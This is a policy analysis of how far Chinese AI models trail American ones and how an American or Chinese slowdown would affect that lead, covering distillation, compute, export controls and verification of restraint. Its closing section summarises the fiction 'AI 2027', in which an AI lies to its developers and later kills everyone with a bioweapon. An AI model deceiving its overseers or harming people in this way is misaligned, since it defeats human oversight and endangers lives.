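The longest record of the US lead comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of standard tests into one number. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. That average includes models from outside China, though people often treat it as the Chinese gap because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. It also covers a different period from the seven-month average, which includes 2023, when Chinese models were much further behind.

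Epoch AI's own scores also suggest a lag longer than four months. The open models were 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier advances in jumps. A Chinese model may match a four-month-old American one just before a much better American model is released.

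Lead time can be longer than the age of the American model that China has just matched. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, caused months of alarm in Washington starting in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) expected China to have an equivalent before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, about ten months after the alarm began.

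NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. An American government study in May found a gap similar to the one on secret tests. Ihle suspects that Chinese companies "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. If he is right, estimates based on public tests understate the American lead.

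Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which Qi presented as the difference in overall performance. The figure comes from scores on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (The Next Web, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower score, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Because the scores measure how much people like the answers, they can't be used to calculate the American lead in months.

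Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is one analyst's personal estimate, but if ChinaTalk is right about this behaviour, comparisons of released models understate the lead.

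The gap can also change within months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about a year. But by late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag might grow to nine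 months as the United States restricted access to rented chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

Seven months is a reasonable middle value, with four and ten as plausible extremes.

### How quickly a slowdown uses up the lead

Suppose each country normally makes one month of progress per month and the American lead is L months. If the United States slows to a fraction *a* of normal speed while China moves at a fraction *b*, the lead shrinks by *b* − *a* months each month and disappears after L/(*b* − *a*) months. If *b* is no greater than *a*, the lead never disappears.

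If the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed while China keeps its current pace, China catches up in 7/(1 − 0.5) = 14 months. If China also slows to three quarters of its normal speed because it has less to copy, catching up takes 7/(0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months. The speeds in the table are invented for illustration.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months to parity, lead of 4 | Months to parity, lead of 7 | Months to parity, lead of 10 |
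|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |

China's speed during the slowdown can matter more than the size of the US lead, which is the focus of most public argument. In the half-speed case, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months if China's speed is 1. Starting with a ten-month lead would extend that to 20 months, while a Chinese speed of 0.75 would extend it to 28. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that analysts of pacing should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down.

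Chinese AI capabilities can be divided into those built with domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, training on American models' outputs, purchased training materials and espionage. An American slowdown would affect these American sources differently. Chinese companies would have less to learn from American models that improved more slowly, but smuggled chips would work just as well as before.

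The formula also holds China's speed constant, but, as Gan argued, a laggard has less to absorb as the gap closes. Suppose that copying accounts for half of China's normal speed and that its contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the United States moved at three quarters of its normal speed, its lead would fall from seven months to 3.5 and then stay there, because China would by then also have slowed to three quarters of its normal speed. At half speed, the United States would still lead by about three months after a year. China would catch up in about 15 months if the United States moved at a quarter of its normal speed.

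### How drafting works

Drafting means progressing more cheaply by following a leader, so it begins with the leader's spending. American companies teach their models difficult skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that these companies now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

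Once an American company sells access to the finished model, a rival can send it questions, record the answers and train its own model on them. Toner (2026) described this technique, called distillation, to a Senate committee. The rival gets worked examples of the skill without paying for the failed attempts. In one demonstration, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

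Followers can save money in other ways too. ChinaTalk explains that frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and for far less some months later. Followers can also adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, read about promising techniques, or steal secrets. CNAS (2026) notes that once one Chinese developer's model has gained a new skill, other Chinese developers can distil it from that model. Distillation also shifts some of the computing work to American data centres, which frees Chinese chips for other uses.

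These methods stop working when there is nobody ahead to follow. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits distillation well. It fits less well for a Chinese developer with its own research programme, which would keep advancing if the United States stopped.

American companies say Chinese firms have distilled their models on a large scale. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September it attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five firms. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, stresses that such figures are companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified. Message counts also don't show how much the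 copying helped.

Some analysts think distillation helped less than one might infer from the numbers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns that Anthropic first disclosed had a very mixed impact, since developers use much of what they extract to clean and organise existing data. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have published genuine innovations. SCSP adds that benchmark scores don't show how much of a model's performance comes from those innovations and how much from copying.

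ChinaTalk considers the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to have the best available estimate of the American lead. It starts from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

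Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months, and recovering 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or four times the compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as four times as many chips would. Saif Khan, another Washington researcher, similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. However, the Institute for Progress had little evidence and relied partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because it also includes cheaper data, borrowed methods and theft.

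These figures give another way to estimate how long a slowdown could last. Chinese companies near parity would have almost nothing left to copy and would depend on their own compute, which alone would have left them 13 months behind. If they gained nothing lasting from earlier copying, L would be 13, and the United States could run at half speed for 26 months. In practice they would keep some of what they had learned, so the answer should fall between 14 and 26 months.

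### If American companies stop the copying

American companies are trying to end distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99% fall in the data that distillers collect, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. ChinaTalk is also cautious. Resellers offer access through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

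Hiding a model's reasoning protects it least from being copied in software work, where a customer can see each action the model takes, such as editing a file or running a test. In ChinaTalk's view, this is also where China has benefited most from following the United States and has come closest to catching up. It may be the most dangerous area too, since a model that can write software on its own can help build its successors or break into other people's computer systems.

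If the measures against distillation work, the American lead will grow, perhaps towards 13 months, but Chinese progress will no longer slow much when American progress does. Under the formula, if the United States has a 13-month lead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up in 26 months. With a seven-month lead and China at three-quarters speed, it takes 28 months. On these numbers, ending distillation would add little to the time available for pacing, although it would put the United States further ahead throughout.

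Some Chinese companies may stop depending on American models anyway. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distillation could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass the frontier. He admitted that this decision was making ByteDance fall behind. A competitor that doesn't use distillation would be further behind today, but an American slowdown would delay it less.

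### Pacing and release delays

ChinaTalk examined two forms of American restraint. In one, the government or the companies limit the inputs to research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would give up a substantial part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that followers benefit less from a leader that slows down. The main other reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a developer back proportionally less.

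At 3.25 months per doubling, an American developer that halved its research compute would fall back by 3.25 months, cutting a seven-month lead to 3.75 months. If it cut its research compute by three quarters, it would fall back by 6.5 months and lose nearly the whole lead. The loss would occur only once if the remaining compute kept growing at the old rate. A cap that also stopped that growth would reduce the lead further every month, as in the parity formula. Both policies are called pacing, but their effects on the lead could be very different.

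In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies continue their research but hold finished models back for longer to test their safety. Suppose drafting saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by six more months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the best public American and Chinese models might hardly change.

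If American companies delayed releases by six months, China might lose less than six months, since some of its progress does not depend on American models. If it lost three, its released models would come three months closer to the released American ones but fall three months further behind the models inside American companies. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it. A government that followed only public rankings might think the lead was shrinking and end the policy.

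Release delays do not prevent accidents inside a company before release or stop a spy from stealing an unreleased model, and the arithmetic accounts for neither risk. Delays would also cost the companies money, which could slow their research later, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

### The argument from compute

Parrack's argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, depends less on a lead measured in months. He assumes that companies would keep putting AI to work across the economy while their research slowed. He puts the American lead in research at a few months and the lead in compute, about nine to one, at years, and the country would keep its chips if it slowed its research.

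Other estimates of the ratio vary because they count different things. The AI Futures Project gives China about 15% of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China 10%, which leaves the United States with about 75%, five times China's share. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at roughly ten. The Institute for Progress figure of 16 covers only the leading developers. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought that American labs had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

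It is also uncertain how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. If each doubling of compute takes 3.25 months, nine times the compute gives a lead of about ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. But research doesn't divide neatly into parallel tasks. He estimates that if their models were equally capable, a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The American lab could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used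 twice its rival's compute, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast.

If American labs already had this advantage, the gap should have grown by most of a month every month. That doesn't match Epoch's average of seven months since 2023 or the British finding that the gap narrowed in 2026. One explanation is that China has made up for its shortage of compute by copying American research. Another is that AI has so far done too little of the research for chips to have their full effect. If copying is the explanation, American labs will struggle to turn faster research into a growing lead until they can stop it.

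Parrack adds that the country with more compute can run more AI workers in business and, if necessary, in the military. If the United States had nine times China's compute, and each country put an amount equal to half of China's compute into research, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else, since (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. But a country with many AI workers may use them badly. According to Astral Codex Ten, China is most likely to lead in applying AI, in factories, robots and weapons for example, even if its models are a year or two behind.

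He also argues that pacing may slow the United States only a little, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. These delays are weaker evidence about the country than about the company, since other American developers could keep working while OpenAI stopped.

### If China pools, buys or steals what it lacks

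Parrack considers three objections to his argument from compute: that China might pool its compute while the United States cannot, that export controls might fail during an American slowdown, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling China's compute would hardly change the national ratio of nine to one, but it could change the ratio between the largest American and Chinese projects, which is the one that matters for research. If the largest Chinese lab holds a quarter of China's compute, an American lab with 3.5 times as much has 0.875 of the Chinese total, slightly less than a single Chinese national programme would have. Parrack thinks that each American frontier lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, which would partly answer this objection. Hindustan Times likewise reports that America's technology giants individually have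 more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. But those giants use many of their chips to serve customers, and a lab that rents from one of them doesn't control its whole stock. A pooled Chinese programme would probably still be smaller than a pooled American one, so the objection is strongest if American companies can't work together. Pooling would also take chips away from China's own firms and their customers.

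Export controls are a more serious weakness, because the compute advantage depends on them. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But China also uses American chips, which should account for about two thirds of its total computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just below the legal limits, and smugglers bring in others.

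Renting is the largest source. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If looser rules let China double its compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from nine to 4.5. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months, the United States would lose about three months of its lead. If China quadrupled its compute, the loss would be 6.5 months, about as much as the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation.

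At the end of 2026, limits on renting chips were tightening and at least one Chinese release had been delayed. Enforcement seems to work where governments attempt it. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But Washington had also approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China in January 2026, and a later government could relax the rules again. A slowdown lasting several years would need controls that last as long. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes on both chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though the company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition.

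The United States could lose its lead in models overnight if another state stole their weights, the numbers that training produces. The thief could then run the models without training them. Parrack concedes that the American lead is largely an illusion as long as another state can steal weights or research secrets, and he doesn't think the labs are on course to protect themselves against a state. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because the labs would gain time to improve their security.

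But pacing also makes a stolen model valuable for longer. If the frontier moves at half speed, a stolen model takes twice as long to fall a given distance behind. The extra time therefore helps only if the labs use it to become more secure, and it would be safest to secure the weights before slowing down. Even after a theft, the United States would have more chips to run the model on.

The United States could lose its lead by accident if it measured the lead wrongly. Suppose American officials believe the lead is seven months and plan to run at half speed while China continues at full speed. They expect parity after 14 months. If they need three months to recognise that China is close and return to full speed, they should begin in month 11. But if the lead was really four months, China will have drawn level in month eight. Parrack's fallback argument is that at parity the United States could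 still deploy about nine times as much AI, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That would help in most forms of competition, but less in cyber conflict if a slightly better attacker can find a weakness that all the defenders have missed.

### If AI starts to build its successors

Recursive self-improvement would upset most of this arithmetic, which assumes a month of research will produce about as much progress next year as it does today. Suppose research becomes three times as fast once a country's AI passes a certain level of skill. A leader that reaches that level seven months early and continues will have made the equivalent of 21 months of further progress at today's pace by the time the laggard reaches it. If the leader instead stops there for safety, the laggard catches up after seven months and then gains a lead of three months of progress, at today's pace,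 for every month until the leader restarts.

The larger stock of American chips might make up for a late restart. If American research were still 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the United States would make 5.7 months of progress each month while China made three, and would recover from a one-month delay in about five weeks. This assumes that research speed stays constant after the threshold. If it keeps rising with capability, China, once ahead, could do research faster with fewer chips, and the United States might not catch up. No estimate of today's gap can show which would happen.

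Chinese developers may also be slow to reach that point. Researchers at Chinese labs told Hindustan Times that recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have. But AI research is mostly software work, the area where, according to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, say their own models are already speeding up their research.

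Public models would be a poor guide to how close either country was. A lab that uses its best model to do research has less reason to release it, and the two months ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models could become much longer on both sides. The United States can safely slow down for a long time if progress stays gradual. If progress might accelerate suddenly, the United States would need to know what Chinese labs can do internally and be able to return to full speed within weeks.

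## What China would give up by slowing down, and how Washington would read it

If China slowed its AI development while the United States carried on, it would fall further behind. How much it would lose depends on whether it could catch up later and how much its government needs the most advanced models.

### Development as security

Chinese policy often treats slow development as a danger in itself. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites an analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI policy, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which it describes as a common phrase in Communist Party circles. It uses the title to sum up a period when Beijing was loosening its rules on AI. The argument was therefore about domestic regulation, but it applies with more force to a pause, which would hold companies back further than those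 rules did.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a similar argument in a September 2026 essay, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition. He wants innovation to be the driving force and security the "baseline requirement".

Chen also sets out six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime itself (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Several of these risks come from foreign users of AI, who could spread propaganda with deepfakes or find flaws in Chinese computer systems. A Chinese pause would remove none of these foreign risks and might weaken the country's defences. Chen warned that states with an AI advantage may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards (Business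 Standard, 2026, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*). By this reasoning, being behind in AI is already a security problem for China, and a pause would prolong it.

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face the gaps squarely" and redouble its efforts, as quoted in Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*. openDemocracy connects public anxiety about AI with a saying that Chinese schoolchildren learn, "Backwardness brings on beatings by others." At a forum in Hong Kong late in 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, so he objects more to a general slowdown than to limits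 on particular systems.

How firmly Beijing holds this view has depended on how far behind it feels. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which the government puts growth first when it thinks China is technologically weak, and tightens control when it feels strong. Between 2020 and late 2022, many in the party believed China had matched or even passed the United States in key areas of AI. The government wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Then ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the government published a softer version that July.

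These rules dealt with content and corporate power, not dangerous capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about whether China would slow frontier AI development. But if the pattern holds, Beijing is more likely to consider slowing down when the gap with the United States looks small, and American measures that widen the gap make Beijing less likely to consider it.

The pattern has been harder to apply since early 2025, when the success of the developer DeepSeek made Chinese leaders confident about AI while the economy was still weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of that year. A government counting on AI for growth has an economic reason not to slow it down, even if it feels secure.

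### How much ground a pause would lose

Suppose China is seven months behind and stops frontier development for six months. If it then moves at the same speed as the United States, it will remain 13 months behind.

The result changes if China can copy. In the earlier example of an American slowdown, copying normally accounted for half of China's speed, and its contribution grew in proportion to the gap. Under the same assumptions, China would restart after the pause at about 1.4 times American speed. The gap would shrink from 13 months to about 9.6 after a year and about 8.1 after two.

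On the same assumptions, a leader that paused for six months would also regain most of its lead, because a rival with little left to copy slows down. But the leader would still reach every later capability six months late, since it has nobody ahead to learn from. If China paused instead, it would end up close to its original path, because it could learn from the progress the United States had made in the meantime. In that respect, the follower loses less by pausing than the leader does.

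China can make up the time lost in a pause only if it can still copy American models when it restarts. If American companies managed to stop all copying, a six-month pause would set China back six months permanently. By protecting its models, the United States therefore increases what China would lose by slowing down.

What the leader does while China is behind also matters. In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, a leader seven months ahead gained the equivalent of 21 months of progress before its rival reached the same threshold. A six-month pause by the rival would have extended the lead to 13 months and the leader's gain to the equivalent of 39 months of progress. A cheap way to catch up would help China little if, by then, the leader had stopped selling access to its best models or had already used them to do something decisive.

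China gives up less by pausing during a chip shortage, because it loses only the work that its limited supply of chips could have done. It will have more to give up as production grows. Kyle Chan, in congressional testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, cited a report that Chinese chip plants aimed to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a plant cuts chips.) If they succeed, a pause after the expansion could leave about five times as much new domestic capacity unused as a pause before it. China would therefore give up least by pausing during the shortage, but that is also when outsiders have most reason to think that it had no choice.

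Capital may be harder to replace than chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. A Chinese start-up that paused would still have to pay its researchers but would have no new model to show investors, and some of the researchers might leave before it resumed.

### Competing through applications

China may not need the best models as much as the United States does. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The government's "AI Plus" programme covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Robotics is prominent in the latest five-year plan and is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The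 Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

Astral Codex Ten calls China's strategy "fast follow". China would take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Meanwhile, it would accept models one to two years behind America's and use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. It would try to win on applications while the better American models were used mostly to answer questions. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, adds that China should persuade as many countries as possible to adopt its AI.

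A state with such a plan could stop training larger models and lose fairly little if it kept deploying the ones it had. The United States relies more on having the best models, so by this argument it would give up more by stopping.

China may not be as good at applying technology as the plan requires. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding points to limited adoption of earlier digital technologies and to regulatory obstacles. That essay came before the latest surge in use, and openDemocracy reports that more than 600 million people in China now use generative AI. But chatting with a model is much easier than reorganising a factory around one, so the number of users doesn't settle the question.

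Applications also depend on the models underneath them. Foreign developers choose Chinese models because they perform well and cost little or nothing. If China paused at the frontier and its models did not improve for a year, some of those developers would switch to newer ones, and China would begin to lose the users its strategy depends on. The security services have a more direct interest in the frontier. Chen wrote in April 2026 that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). A lead in robots would do little to ease the ministry's fear of foreign AI breaking into its networks.

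Astral Codex Ten also argues that the Chinese accept a gap of one to two years because they don't really believe in recursive self-improvement. This may be changing, as the panellists in Hong Kong, including some of China's most senior AI advisers, reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. If Beijing came to expect a sudden acceleration, it would have much less reason to think that applications could make up for weaker models.

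China would lose least by pausing if AI improves gradually, existing models are good enough for most uses, and China can still learn from American ones. If a few months at the frontier prove decisive, China would risk more by pausing than the United States would, because the United States would start with a lead. But when pausing is easier for China, Washington also learns less from it about China's intentions, since a hostile government that cared mainly about applications could stop frontier training too.

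### How Americans have explained Chinese delays and rules

There is no clear public case of the Chinese government or a leading Chinese developer choosing to slow frontier work for safety. Senior Chinese AI executives have generally not advocated it either, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Evidence of how Washington would read such a choice therefore has to come from cases that only resemble it.

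Analysts usually attribute delays in Chinese AI models to a shortage of chips. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan wrote that DeepSeek's next model, R2, might be late because the company could not get enough high-end chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". Reuters linked Z.AI's possible delay in late 2026 to tighter limits on rented chips. Neither company claimed to be holding back, so these explanations may well be right. But because of them, American analysts will think first of a shortage, even if a later delay is deliberate.

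ByteDance came closer to choosing a slower path when it gave up distillation, but it did so to surpass the frontier eventually. A company can choose to go slower for now without intending restraint.

American experts have mostly attributed China's rules for AI companies to the Communist Party's wish to control information. Developers file their generative AI services with the internet regulator, whose teams check how models answer politically sensitive questions. Filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The experts' explanation seems fair, because these checks can delay a product but don't limit what a laboratory builds internally.

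In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Chan's testimony, which compared China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project, suggests that these orders are closer to investment than to restraint. Beijing gives up some computing power now, but the orders guarantee customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Domestic companies already had nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. The aim would be to have more computing power later that Washington cannot cut off.

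Beijing's proposals for global governance have divided American observers. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and again objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Fortune, 2026). In 2025, a group of prominent Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a part in international discussions. The paper also noted that the association could represent China abroad without imposing binding rules that might make Chinese developers less competitive.

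The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risks of superhuman AI, is more hopeful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that the association's leaders include scientists who have warned publicly that such systems could be deadly. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reports that one of them, Zeng Yi, told a commentator from the party newspaper, People's Daily, that it was better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety. Zeng also said that countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development, which puts much of the burden on the United States.

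The sceptics have the stronger argument about what these proposals reveal, because a state gives up no capability by proposing an international body. MIRI's evidence still matters because, if China did slow down, Washington could point to a public record of senior Chinese scientists arguing for it and more easily believe that the slowdown was deliberate.

Domestic politics would also affect how Washington interprets a Chinese slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Qi, said it was important to stay ahead of China. Officials who designed the chip controls for that purpose would be inclined to credit them with any slowdown, while critics who think the controls have failed should be less convinced that a chip shortage caused it. Chan thinks export controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run. If he is right, a slowdown in 2026 would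 be weaker evidence that China chose restraint than the same slowdown some years later.

### Evidence that would separate choice from necessity

Officials in Washington who believed that a shortage had forced China to slow down would have a reason to prolong the shortage, much as Dulles wanted to press harder after the Soviet troop cuts. China would therefore need to offer evidence of restraint that a shortage could not explain. No government has yet offered such evidence in AI, so the tests in the table are suggestions based on the logic of costly signals.

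| Evidence | Why it would suggest a choice | Main cost to China | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips left idle under inspection | China visibly has the means to continue | Lost computing, and exposure of its hardware | Other chips may be running elsewhere |
| Cancelling a training run already funded | The developer had the money and chips it needed | Money spent, and a model it does not get | The run may have been failing |
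| Restraint kept up after chip supply improves | The shortage has eased but the limit remains | A growing amount of unused capacity | Secret training |
| Giving up distillation | A state short of chips needs copying more | Possibly about half a year of progress | American defences may already have stopped it |

Idle chips are weak evidence of restraint, because they may be faulty or lack electricity, or engineers may be unable to connect enough of them to train a large model. Inspectors would first need to see the whole cluster working. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to produce about 1.25 million AI chips between them in 2026. If China left a tenth of that number idle for six months, and a chip stays useful for four years, it would lose about an eighth of the value of 125,000 chips. Beijing might worry more about the inspection, because foreigners would learn how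 well Chinese chips work in large groups and might find smuggled American ones.

A cancelled training run would be convincing evidence of restraint only if outsiders had known about the run beforehand and inspectors had records showing that the model was still improving when the developer stopped. Otherwise the developer could present a failure as restraint. The developer would also have to delete the partly trained model or put it under seal. If it didn't, it could resume the work later and lose only time. Even then, it would keep its engineers and data and could use the chips for something else.

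Chinese restraint would be most persuasive if it outlasted the chip shortage. Suppose Beijing announced a ceiling on the size of training runs now and kept to it while its domestic chip supply grew fivefold. Each year, a shortage would become a less plausible explanation for the ceiling, and China would give up more by keeping it. China could still use the new chips for applications, which would soften the loss, but inspectors would have to verify that it did. This test would take at least a year or two, which may be too slow if AI is advancing quickly.

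Washington could test China's restraint sooner by licensing a limited number of chips, for hospitals for example, and checking whether Chinese frontier training stayed under the ceiling. This would risk part of the US advantage, and selling China more chips would be politically difficult.

Unlike most concessions China could make, giving up distillation couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a chip shortage, because a country short of chips depends more on copying. American companies could partly check compliance by watching their own systems for suspicious accounts, without inspecting Chinese data centres. By the Institute for Progress's rough estimate, China would lose about 6.5 months of progress. The offer would have to cover resellers and foreign subsidiaries, and China would have to make it before American defences made large-scale distillation impossible, since after that it would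 have nothing to give up. As ByteDance's decision showed, stopping distillation can be part of a plan to overtake the leader, so Washington would also want a limit on training.

Evidence of spare chips could also backfire on China. American officials who saw a large idle cluster might conclude that export controls were too loose and tighten them. China would then lose computing power because it had proved it was holding back. Beijing would have good reason to demand that Washington promise, before any inspection, not to use the findings to set new limits. A president could make that promise, but Congress could still pass tighter controls.

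## The American argument for restraint from strength, and the case against it

Americans who want their country to slow down while it is ahead make two arguments, often without separating them. The first is that the United States can give up part of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. The second is that it can use its lead to persuade China to slow down too, because a country that holds back while it is ahead is easier to believe. The first argument works even if Beijing ignores or misreads the slowdown, provided China doesn't overtake the United States, but the second requires the slowdown to change what Beijing believes or wants.

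### Spending the lead on safety

An early version of the first argument appears in *AI 2027*, a work of fiction by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). It imagines an American developer called OpenBrain whose AI does most of its research. Staff discover that the AI has been lying to them. China, which has stolen one of OpenBrain's models, is only a few months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, its AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a less capable model. The government merges the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more computing power, and outside researchers help it switch to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. Together they then build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that does what its overseers want.

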